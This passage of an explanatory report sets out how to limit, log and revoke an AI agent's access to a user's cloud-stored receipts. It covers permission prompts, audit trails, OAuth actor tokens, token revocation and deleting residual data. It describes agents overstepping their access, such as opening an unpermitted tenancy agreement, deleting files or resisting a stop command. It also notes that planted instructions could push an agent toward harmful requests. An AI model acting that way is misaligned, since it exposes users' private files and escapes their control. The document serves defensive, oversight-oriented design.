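The most promising way to reduce fatigue is therefore to make many prompts unnecessary. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to chosen files and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Inside such limits the agent can work without asking, because a mistake can do only limited damage. Parkinson and colleagues point out that approval systems rarely consider which permissions an agent already holds or how often it has asked. In their proposal, an agent that uses up its budget of extra permissions sends its owner one combined request instead of many small ones.

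### Which acts need a prompt in the receipts job

The opening screen should cover everything the spreadsheet clearly requires. After that, the agent should ask again only when it wants to open a file the user didn't include, change something the user already had, create something extra or involve another company. The gateway should refuse a few actions without asking, because they are very dangerous and very unlikely to help with receipts.

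| Act | What the gateway does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read any of the 240 receipts, more than once if necessary | Allows it | The opening screen covers it |
| Send a scan to the listed text-recognition company | Allows it | The opening screen names the company |
| Save the one new spreadsheet | Allows it | This is the task |
| Read the hotel receipt after the user picks it from Downloads | Allows it | Picking the file is the permission |
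| Read a file outside the folder that the user hasn't picked | **Asks** | The user may not want it included |
| Rename, edit or move a receipt, including to the trash | **Asks** | It changes the user's originals |
| Make a second spreadsheet | **Asks** | The user wanted one |
| Pass receipts to a company that isn't on the list | **Asks** | The user agreed to the listed companies only |
| Use receipts for training, advertising or human review | Refuses; the supplier must ask separately | The task doesn't need it |
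| Email or share the spreadsheet | Refuses | The user can check it and send it |
| Erase a file permanently | Refuses | Nobody can undo it |
| Use a password found in a file | Refuses | It opens accounts the user never mentioned |

The hotel receipt example shows how to get permission without a prompt, and macOS already works this way in places. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) distinguishes consent, which the user gives by answering a question, from intent, which they show by choosing a file in an app's "Open" window. macOS doesn't need to ask whether an app may open a file the user has just chosen.

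The refusals in the last rows are deliberately stricter than the clause, which would let the user approve almost anything. A planted instruction could make the agent ask for something harmful when the user is tired of questions. If the gateway refuses to email the receipts without asking the user, the user can't approve it by mistake.

The gateway can show several requests on one screen and still let the user approve each one separately. If the agent requests permission to rename 30 scans, the gateway can list the old and new names with an empty tick box beside each pair. The user can then approve 28 and leave out two.

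Many users will start the job and walk away, so the agent should carry on with the other receipts and save its questions for the end. The gateway should treat an unanswered question as a refusal. The user would then come back to a finished spreadsheet, a list of the files the agent couldn't read, and perhaps two or three questions, few enough to read properly.

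## Recording what the agent did

When the user comes back to a finished spreadsheet, nothing in it shows whether the agent also opened their tenancy agreement or sent a scan to a company that wasn't on the list. To check, they need a record of which agent acted, for whom, under which permission and task, on which version of which file, with what result, and where any content went. The gateway's entries for one receipt and for the spreadsheet might look like this:

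| Field | A read | A write |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 58 | 243 |
| Time (UTC) | 14 November 2026, 10:42:07 | 14 November 2026, 11:03:55 |
| Agent | Example Ltd receipts agent, version 3.2, run 7f21 | The same |
| Acting for | User 4471 | User 4471 |
| Task | T-19, one spreadsheet of receipts | T-19, one spreadsheet of receipts |
| Permission | Access clause, paragraph 1: read | Access clause, paragraph 2: create one file |
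| File and version | r-057, version 1 | s-001, version 1 |
| Result | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Content went to | Example Ltd and the two listed companies | The user's private folder "Spreadsheets" |
| Hash of previous entry | a91c… | 5be0… |

The version matters because someone may replace a receipt after the agent has read it, and a total that now looks wrong may have been right for the older file. The run number separates this job from others the same agent did that day.

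Microsoft's audit log for its own assistant, Copilot, already gives businesses something close to this. It records the agent's identifier and version, the files the agent used, whether it read, created or changed each one, and whether the attempt succeeded. The log can also flag a file in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. Similar logs for other companies' AI apps cost extra.

### When the agent looks like the user

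An agent with an access token acts on the user's permission, so the storage service may record its actions under the user's name. South warns that many systems log an agent's call and a person's click identically, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent or the person opened a file. That can matter a great deal in a dispute over who was responsible.

Google's business log is better than this. According to Google's *Drive log events*, the "actor" is the user's email address, but separate fields name the outside app and the method it used. An administrator could see that Example Ltd's software read a receipt on an employee's behalf. But if the receipts agent, its helpers and the supplier's advertising system all share an app identity, the administrator couldn't tell which of them read it. An agent working in the user's logged-in browser would be even harder to spot.

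When an app uses organisation-wide permissions, Microsoft's log may list the user as "app@sharepoint", which shows that software acted but not which person it acted for.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the software company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor "across all environments". They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That inference is too strong, because the 72% of organisations that fell short would include one that can trace its agents in nine systems out of ten.

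### Giving the agent its own identity

Most current proposals put two names in the token, one for the person and one for the agent. The existing OAuth standards already have a field for this, called `act`, short for "actor":

```json
{
  "sub": "user-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "receipts-agent-run-7f21" }
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. A storage service that received this token could check the user's permissions and log both identifiers.

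South describes several ways to create the agent's identity. A company could identify an agent the way it identifies its other background software, adding details such as the model and version. For an agent doing a personal task, the identity could instead derive from the user's session, so that the agent has no authority apart from the user's. The second approach suits the receipts better, since the agent isn't needed once the job is over.

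Suppliers have started selling such identities. Microsoft has one called Entra Agent ID and logs the sign-ins of agents that use it. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment where it runs, so a stolen credential won't work elsewhere. But South found little compatibility between companies' systems, so an agent that works with Drive, OneDrive and Dropbox might need a separate identity for each.

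OpenAI has ChatGPT's agent cryptographically sign its web requests so that websites can verify where they came from. A website can't tell from the signature what the user asked for. The signature also makes the agent easier to block, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's shopping assistant. Suppliers may be reluctant to identify their agents until website owners promise to admit them.

Helper agents complicate record-keeping because some exist for only a few seconds. Surapani and colleagues describe a proposal in which each agent adds a signed record when it passes work on, forming a chain that starts with the person's original approval and that anyone can verify. But a signature proves only that someone with the right key approved a task, not that the user who asked for a spreadsheet meant the agent to open a particular file. Surapani and colleagues doubt that more cryptography would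 help.

### What users can see in the storage log

Storage providers show businesses far more than they show individuals, and the largest difference is in reads.

| Account | Changes to files | Reads | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive, personal | Yes | **Not listed** | Not stated |
| Google Drive, business | Yes | Yes, on supported plans | Six months |
| OneDrive, personal | Yes | **No** | 30 days for the whole drive |
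| OneDrive, work or school | Yes | Yes, with some repeats left out | 180 days, or longer on dearer plans |
| Dropbox, personal | Yes | **Not listed** | Not stated |
| Dropbox, team | On Business Plus, Advanced and Enterprise | Unclear | January 2017, or when the team joined |

Google's *Check activity & file versions* describes an activity panel that covers edits, renaming, moves, uploads and sharing, but not viewing. An outside developer can't easily add a record of views, because the Drive activity API has no "view" action and no category for agents, judging by the lists CData publishes for its connector.

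Microsoft's *See comments and activity on your OneDrive files* describes a similar panel for OneDrive. Peony's *OneDrive Analytics in 2025* states that personal accounts can't identify individual viewers, but Peony sells a competing product, so it has a reason to stress this weakness. There is less evidence for personal Dropbox accounts. TechToday lists edits, additions, deletions, moves and sharing among the events users can check.

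Someone with a personal account can therefore find out whether a receipt has changed, but probably not whether an agent read their tenancy agreement. For the receipts job, a record of what the agent read would be more useful, because a leak is a worse risk than a changed receipt.

Business logs have gaps too. Until May 2024, the Drive log didn't show administrators downloads made through Google's programming interfaces, according to Google's *Introducing audit logs for these API-based actions* (2024). Google now logs an app's reads as "Item content accessed", so an administrator who searches only for views and downloads will miss them.

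Dropbox's documentation doesn't make clear whether its activity reports record when someone reads a file. *View team activity in the admin console* lists adding, editing, moving and deleting as examples of file-level activity, but Dropbox suggests elsewhere that administrators can use its reports to investigate "Who accessed this file?" Before connecting an agent, a business that needs a log of reads should open a harmless file and check whether Dropbox records it.

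### Why the two logs need matching

The storage log shows which files were read, but not why or where their contents went next. The gateway's log records the task and the destination, but not reads that bypass the gateway. If a thief or another of the supplier's systems uses the token directly with the storage provider, only the storage log will show the extra reads.

Matching the logs means pairing their entries by file, action and time. Suppose the storage log shows 243 reads by Example Ltd's app and the gateway's log shows 241. The two unmatched reads might be retries after a dropped connection, but if they happened at three in the morning, the supplier would need to explain them.

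A mismatch can have an innocent cause. After Microsoft logs that a user has opened a file, it doesn't log further access by that user to the same file for five minutes. If the user looks at a receipt at 10:40 and an agent using their identity reads it at 10:42, the agent's read may never appear in the log. Dropbox can also take up to 24 hours to show a team member's actions, so it makes sense to wait a day before comparing records.

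Refused attempts need checking as well, because an agent that keeps trying to open private files is worrying even if it fails every time. *Audit logs for access attempts* (_Mk_Andrada, 2023), a Microsoft forum thread, describes a test that produced no log entry for files the test user wasn't allowed to open. One old test isn't conclusive, but the gateway should log its own refusals in any case.

Google's business log also records searches made through its public Drive interfaces, including the query. If the receipts agent searched for "passport", an administrator could find out even if the agent didn't open any files.

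### Keeping the record trustworthy and small

The supplier is best placed to write the detailed log, but it also has the most to hide if something goes wrong. The storage provider's log is a check on the supplier only if they are different companies. With Gemini in Drive, Google keeps both logs. The gateway should write the supplier's log rather than the agent, because otherwise an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the evidence.

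The last row of the sample entries helps to reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

`hash 58 = H(entry 58, including hash 57)`

If someone alters entry 58 later, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 59. The supplier could hide this by recalculating every hash from 58 onwards, so it should send the final hash to the user when the job ends, or publish it somewhere the supplier can't change it. Even then, only a separate log, such as the storage provider's, can reveal an action that the supplier never logged.

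How long to keep the record depends on when people notice mistakes. The third draft of the access clause sets 90 days, which is enough for most complaints about a spreadsheet but may be too short for an error found while preparing next year's tax return. Google keeps Drive log data for six months, and administrators can't delete it or change the period, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*. Microsoft keeps OneDrive records for 180 days on its standard plan, a year on its premium plan and up to ten years with an add-on. If the supplier gives the user a copy of its log, the user can keep that copy for as long as they like, and the supplier can still delete the original on schedule.

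The log shouldn't duplicate the receipts. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to capture an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning. Those records help in investigating failures, but capturing all of them in full would put every pharmacy purchase in the log and violate the clause, which requires the contents to be left out. Bengio and colleagues also note Google's warning that attackers may target the logs.

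For most purposes, the log only needs file identifiers and versions, because a user who doubts a total can use them to open the original receipt. A file name alone can reveal a medical condition, so the supplier should leave names out of the log and look them up only when the user views it. Hashing a sensitive value doesn't always hide it. For example, there are only 100,000 possible sums from $0.01 to $1,000, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match.

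### Comparing files permitted, opened and needed

With both logs, someone can test whether the clause and the token were tighter than necessary. Suppose the clause permits the 240 files in the folder and the hotel receipt, 241 in all. Three turn out to be warranty leaflets, so the task needs 238. The supplier used a token that gave access to the whole drive, and the agent opened 236 receipts, the three leaflets and the tenancy agreement.

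That makes 240 files opened, which looks reassuring until someone compares the lists:

| Comparison | Files | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The token could open them, but the clause didn't permit it | 11,759 | Use a narrower token |
| Opened but not permitted | 1 | Treat it as a breach and find out where the contents went |
| Permitted but not needed | 3 | Move the leaflets before the next job |
| Needed but not opened | 2 | Add the missing receipts, and ask why the agent didn't report them |

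Opening the leaflets wasn't the agent's fault, because it couldn't know what they were without reading them. Deciding which files the agent needed is always partly a judgement made afterwards, and it is more useful for narrowing next month's permission than for blaming anyone. The same check should cover actions and recipients. For this task, the logs should show one new file, no edits or deletions, and no recipients outside the clause's list of companies.

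On a personal account, the user would have to rely on the supplier's log to see which files the agent opened. If the supplier left the tenancy agreement out of the log, the audit would probably miss it. A narrow token is therefore more useful than a good log to a user who can't check which files were opened, because with one, the storage provider would have refused to hand over the agreement.

### When the law requires a log

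The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and requires their providers to keep those logs. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. They won't apply to an agent that only puts someone's receipts in a spreadsheet, because the act doesn't classify that use as high-risk.

An agent that used expense claims to rate employees would probably be high-risk. Surapani and colleagues point out that even in a listed field such as employment, the act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The act also leaves the design of the log to the provider, so it doesn't require hash chains or a particular kind of agent identity.

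The GDPR applies more widely but requires less detail. Companies generally have to document their processing by category, not file by file. If a log exists, people may have a right to see some of it. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted their data, but not normally which employees had consulted it.

American rules on health records include audit requirements, but they cover healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. They don't apply to a spreadsheet agent just because someone keeps a pharmacy receipt in their own drive. The payment card industry's logging rules bind companies that handle card data by contract rather than by general legislation.

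For most personal agents, then, the duty to keep a detailed log has to come from the access clause. The third draft requires the supplier to keep a record but doesn't entitle the user to see it. Paragraph 5 needs one more sentence: "You can read this record at any time, and we will send you a copy when access ends."

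## Ending access and dealing with what remains

The third draft of the access clause ends the agent's access when the user accepts the spreadsheet or cancels the task, or after seven days. Ending access only stops the agent from opening more files. The supplier still has any copies it made, and any file the agent changed stays changed. Clicking "Disconnect" doesn't remove the copies or repair the files, which are separate jobs.

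### The order of work

1. Stop the running task, including any schedule or trigger that could start it again.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens, first in the storage provider's settings and then in the supplier's app.
3. Withdraw any access the agent passed to helper agents, tools or other companies.
4. Check the original files for damage, then delete the supplier's stored copies.
5. Check that all this worked.

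Stopping the task before revoking access avoids leaving it half done. If the agent has permission to rename 240 receipts and loses access after 100, the folder ends up with two naming systems. But when an agent is deleting files, or the supplier's stop button doesn't respond, the user should immediately revoke access through the storage provider. Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent remotely, and Surapani and colleagues list the ability to intervene while an agent is working as one purpose of an authorisation system.

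Revoking access matters both in Claude and with the storage provider. When a user disconnects a service from Claude, Anthropic deletes its stored tokens. That wouldn't disable a copy a thief had already made, but the storage provider could refuse every copy.

Some access doesn't depend on a token. An agent with Full Disk Access keeps it until the user turns it off on the Mac, and an agent in a logged-in browser keeps working until the user ends that session. Disconnecting one account can also leave other accounts and workspace connections active, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*.

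The user should revoke access before asking for deletion, because an agent that still has access can read the receipts again and make new copies. They should also check the originals first, since the supplier may hold the only surviving copy of a receipt the agent erased. If something has gone wrong, it makes sense to save the chat and the action record as evidence before the request.

To check that access has ended, the user can ask the agent to open a receipt. The request should fail. The user can then ask what they spent at the pharmacy in March. A correct answer means that a copy or summary still exists, but the agent may answer wrongly even if one does. On a business account, an administrator can also search the storage log for reads by the supplier's app after access ended.

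### How an app cancels a token

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way for an app to cancel its own tokens, which engineers usually call RFC 7009. The app sends the storage provider a request containing its own credentials and the token:

```
POST /revoke
token=45ghiukldjahdnhzdauz&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The provider checks that the token belongs to that app, cancels it and replies with the code 200. It sends the same reply if the token was already invalid, so a 200 in the supplier's log doesn't prove that the app cancelled the right token.

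The standard requires providers to let apps cancel refresh tokens but only recommends this for access tokens, so an access token the app already has may keep working until it expires.

Whether disconnecting an app ends its access immediately depends on how the provider builds its access tokens. Some tokens are reference numbers. The storage service has to look up what each one permits on the provider's authorization server, so it detects a cancellation at the next request. Other tokens contain the permissions and expiry time, with a digital signature. The storage service checks the signature itself without contacting the authorization server, so it can't detect that the user has disconnected the app.

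Microsoft Entra, which issues tokens for work and school accounts, uses signed tokens and doesn't support RFC 7009, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Even after an administrator cancels someone's refresh tokens, that person's ordinary access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

### How much an agent can read after the user disconnects it

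Suppose the user disconnects the receipts agent just after it received a signed token that lasts 60 minutes. The supplier's software keeps running and reads four files a minute:

`4 files a minute × 60 minutes = 240 files`

In the worst case, the agent can read all 240 receipts after the user disconnects it. With a five-minute token, the worst case is 20. If users disconnect at random moments, the token will have half its life left on average, so the agent could read 120 receipts with the longer token or 10 with the five-minute one.

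A five-minute token helps only if the refresh token stops working too, because otherwise the agent can get another five-minute token. It also helps less against faster software. A program that copies files without reading them might manage 50 a minute and could take all 240 receipts in under five minutes, and deleting a folder takes only a moment.

South considers expiry times a poor fit for fast agents and suggests also limiting the number of operations. A limit of 250 reads and one new file would cover the receipts job however fast the agent works, with ten spare reads for scans that fail to open. The usual storage scopes have no such counter, so the supplier's gateway would have to count the operations.

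Reading 240 receipts at this pace takes an hour, so the agent would need 12 five-minute tokens instead of one, and a failed renewal could interrupt the job. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". The provider normally sets the lifetime, but the supplier can have its gateway discard the token as soon as the user disconnects. This ends the agent's access immediately, unless someone else has a copy of the token.

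### Continuous access checks

Microsoft's alternative, called continuous access evaluation, has Entra notify the storage service when something important changes. The service checks each token against these notices and can refuse it before it expires, so Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. Microsoft warns that a cancellation may not take effect for up to 15 minutes, long enough for the agent to read 60 receipts.

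The security firm ERNW tested the delay and published the results on its blog, Insinuator, in September 2026. SharePoint, which also stores the files in work OneDrive accounts, mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds. At four files a minute, the agent would process at most two or three more receipts in that time. Microsoft Graph, the interface that outside apps normally use, took from a few seconds to several minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

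Coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. ERNW found support in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could test. Even when a service supports the checks, the app has to request this kind of token and can request an ordinary one instead.

The events that trigger a cut-off affect the user's whole account. They include disabling the account, changing its password and an administrator cancelling all of the user's refresh tokens. Microsoft's list of these events doesn't include withdrawing one app's permission. If an employee disconnects only the receipts agent, its access may therefore not end quickly, and an administrator who wants to end it quickly may have to sign the employee out of everything.

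If no listed event occurs, a longer-lived token is worse because it gives an agent more time to read files. At four files a minute, an agent with access to the whole drive could read 6,720 in 28 hours, more than half of the 12,000. Only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued these longer-lived tokens, and administrators can restore the 60–90 minute lifetime by setting how often people must sign in.

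Microsoft has also been working on software that signs in under its own identity, called a service principal. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) cites a Microsoft community post of 26 August on instant revocation for these identities. Instant revocation could suit agents that don't sign in as a user, since an administrator could cut off the agent without signing out a person.

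### Access the agent has passed on

South calls revocation "largely unsolved" once agents pass their access to others. Some token formats let an agent make a copy of its token with narrower permissions for a helper, without contacting the company that issued the original. But if the user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear way to cancel the helper's copy immediately.

Companies can at least use a common format to warn each other. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a "session revoked" message that identifies the session and can include the time and the reason. The OpenID Foundation has approved the format as a final standard (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*). The message works only between companies that have agreed to exchange it, and a small text-recognition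 firm may not have agreed.

For the receipts, the supplier can avoid most of this problem by never passing the token on. The gateway holds the only copy of the token, gives a helper one scan at a time, and sends images to the text-recognition company instead of giving it access. Closing the gateway then cuts off the helpers and the company, though each may still have images it received earlier.

The supplier should also delete the identity it created for the job. South warns that if someone only revokes a compromised agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and its trusted status with other services, which an attacker could use later. The user of a personal agent can start this process by deleting the agent.

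### What the supplier still has

Residual data is the data that remains after access to the original files has ended. Google tells users that revoking an app's access stops it from reading their data, but that they may need to ask the app's supplier to delete what it already has. In Europe, people can demand that a company erase their personal data, with some exceptions.

Disconnecting rarely deletes anything by itself. ChatGPT keeps saved files, chats and memories after disconnection, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Anthropic stores what Claude retrieves from Drive with the chat that used it, so deleting the chat also deletes that data.

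Search indexes are easy to forget because users don't normally see them. According to Mistral's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?*, the company's assistant, le Chat, indexes a customer's selected Drive or SharePoint files and stores the index on Mistral's servers. If one employee disconnects, the index stays, because colleagues may still be using it. If an administrator disconnects the service for the whole organisation, Mistral schedules the index for permanent deletion. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the company has stopped offering synced indexes of this kind, and ChatGPT now reads connected files live.

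| What remains | Who can delete it | What suppliers promise |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user | OpenAI and Anthropic: deletion within 30 days of the user's request, with exceptions at OpenAI |
| Agent memory | The user, separately from the chats | OpenAI: memories stay until the user deletes them |
| Search index | Often only an administrator | Mistral: deletion after an administrator disconnects the service |
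| Generated files | The user, for files in their own drive; anyone else who has a copy, for theirs | OpenAI: files saved in ChatGPT need separate deletion |
| Backups | Only the supplier and its contractors | Usually just the general deletion deadline, so it's worth asking |
| Trained model | **Nobody**, for a single receipt | Anthropic: may keep de-identified chats for training for up to five years if the user allows it |

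Deleting a file from the drive doesn't immediately clear it from an index. Mistral removes it only after the next synchronisation, and until then it may still turn up in le Chat.

xAI says that its assistant, Grok, stores none of a user's Drive files on its servers and that disconnecting revokes access immediately. These promises don't cover Grok's answers. If an answer lists every shop and sum from a file, the list stays in the conversation after the user deletes the file, so the user should delete the conversation as well.

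Switching a product off may not delete the data it holds. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for team chat channels, archives old sessions with their full transcripts. Anthropic warns that turning Claude Tag off or letting the plan lapse doesn't delete anything, and that an organisation's custom retention setting doesn't apply to the transcripts or its memory.

A trained model is the hardest case, because deleting the training copy of a receipt only keeps it out of future models. Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had built facial recognition software with users' pictures. Everalbum had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Model deletion depends on a regulator taking up the case, so refusing to allow training at the start protects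 the user far better.

### Getting files back

Revoking access doesn't reverse anything the agent did. If the storage provider still has the old file or version, the user can restore it, but only for a limited time. These were the usual limits in 2025:

| Service | Deleted files | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | 30 days in the trash | For uploaded files such as PDFs, 30 days or 100 newer versions, unless the user marks a version to keep |
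| OneDrive, personal | 30 days in the recycle bin | The last 25 |
| OneDrive, work or school | 93 days | Typically the last 500 |
| Dropbox, most personal plans | 30 days | 30 days |
| Dropbox, team plans | 180 days or a year | 180 days or a year |

The 30 days start when the file is deleted, not when the agent's access ends. If the agent moves a receipt to the trash on the first day and loses access after seven days, the user then has about 23 days to notice. The supplier might keep its own copy for another week after the trash is emptied, but nobody should rely on that.

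Before emptying the trash to protect their privacy, a user should check the folder against the original list of 240 files, because emptying the trash removes the easiest way to recover a receipt.

OneDrive can also restore an entire drive to an earlier date. This is useful if the agent has damaged hundreds of files, but it also undoes the user's own changes since that date. When the damage is small, restoring one file at a time is slower but safer.

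Changes that reach other people are harder to undo. The user can stop sharing a file, but anyone who downloaded it keeps their copy. Gmail delays delivery by up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel a message. After that, the user can only ask the recipient to delete it. If the agent accepted a builder's quotation and the user wants to withdraw, the user should tell the builder at once, before the builder buys materials, and may still owe money.

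### Closing terms for the access clause

Paragraph 5 of the third draft doesn't require the supplier to cancel its tokens or confirm that it has done so. This version replaces it:

> 5a. Access ends when you accept the spreadsheet, when you cancel or after seven days, whichever comes first. We will then stop the task, cancel our tokens and end any access we gave to helper agents, tools or other companies. We will not open another file, even if a token still works.
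>
> 5b. Within 30 days after access ends, we and those companies will delete every copy of the receipts and everything we or they made from them, including chats, memories, search indexes and backups. This does not affect files in your own drive.
>
> 5c. We may keep only a record of the agent's actions, without the receipts' contents, for 90 days; any chat you ask us to keep, until you delete it; and anything the law requires us to keep, for as long as it requires. We will not use these for any other purpose.
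>
> 5d. You can read the record at any time, and we will send you a copy when access ends. We will tell you within one day that we have cancelled the tokens. When we finish deleting, we will tell you what we deleted, what we kept and why, and when we will delete the rest.

The supplier has to build the seven-day expiry itself. Google lets users limit some apps' access to 30 or 180 days and notifies them before it ends, but even 30 days is more than four times the limit for the receipts job.

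The phrase "even if a token still works" covers the hour in which the storage service might still accept a signed token. The storage provider couldn't stop the supplier during that hour, but the supplier would breach its contract by opening another receipt.

Deleting data from backups may be the hardest promise to keep. A supplier that overwrites its backups every 90 days can't honestly agree to delete data from them within 30, and it should state the real figure. It should also promise to delete the receipts again if it restores an old backup, because otherwise they could reappear on its servers months later.

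Some suppliers will want broader exceptions than those in 5c. OpenAI's, for example, also cover de-identified chats and security needs. A supplier with a real security need could ask to keep data from "an incident we have told you about, until we finish investigating it".

The confirmation of deletion gives the user a dated, specific statement to hold the supplier to if a receipt turns up later. It isn't proof, because the user can't inspect the supplier's servers. The supplier should email the confirmation, because someone who has just disconnected an agent may never open its app again.
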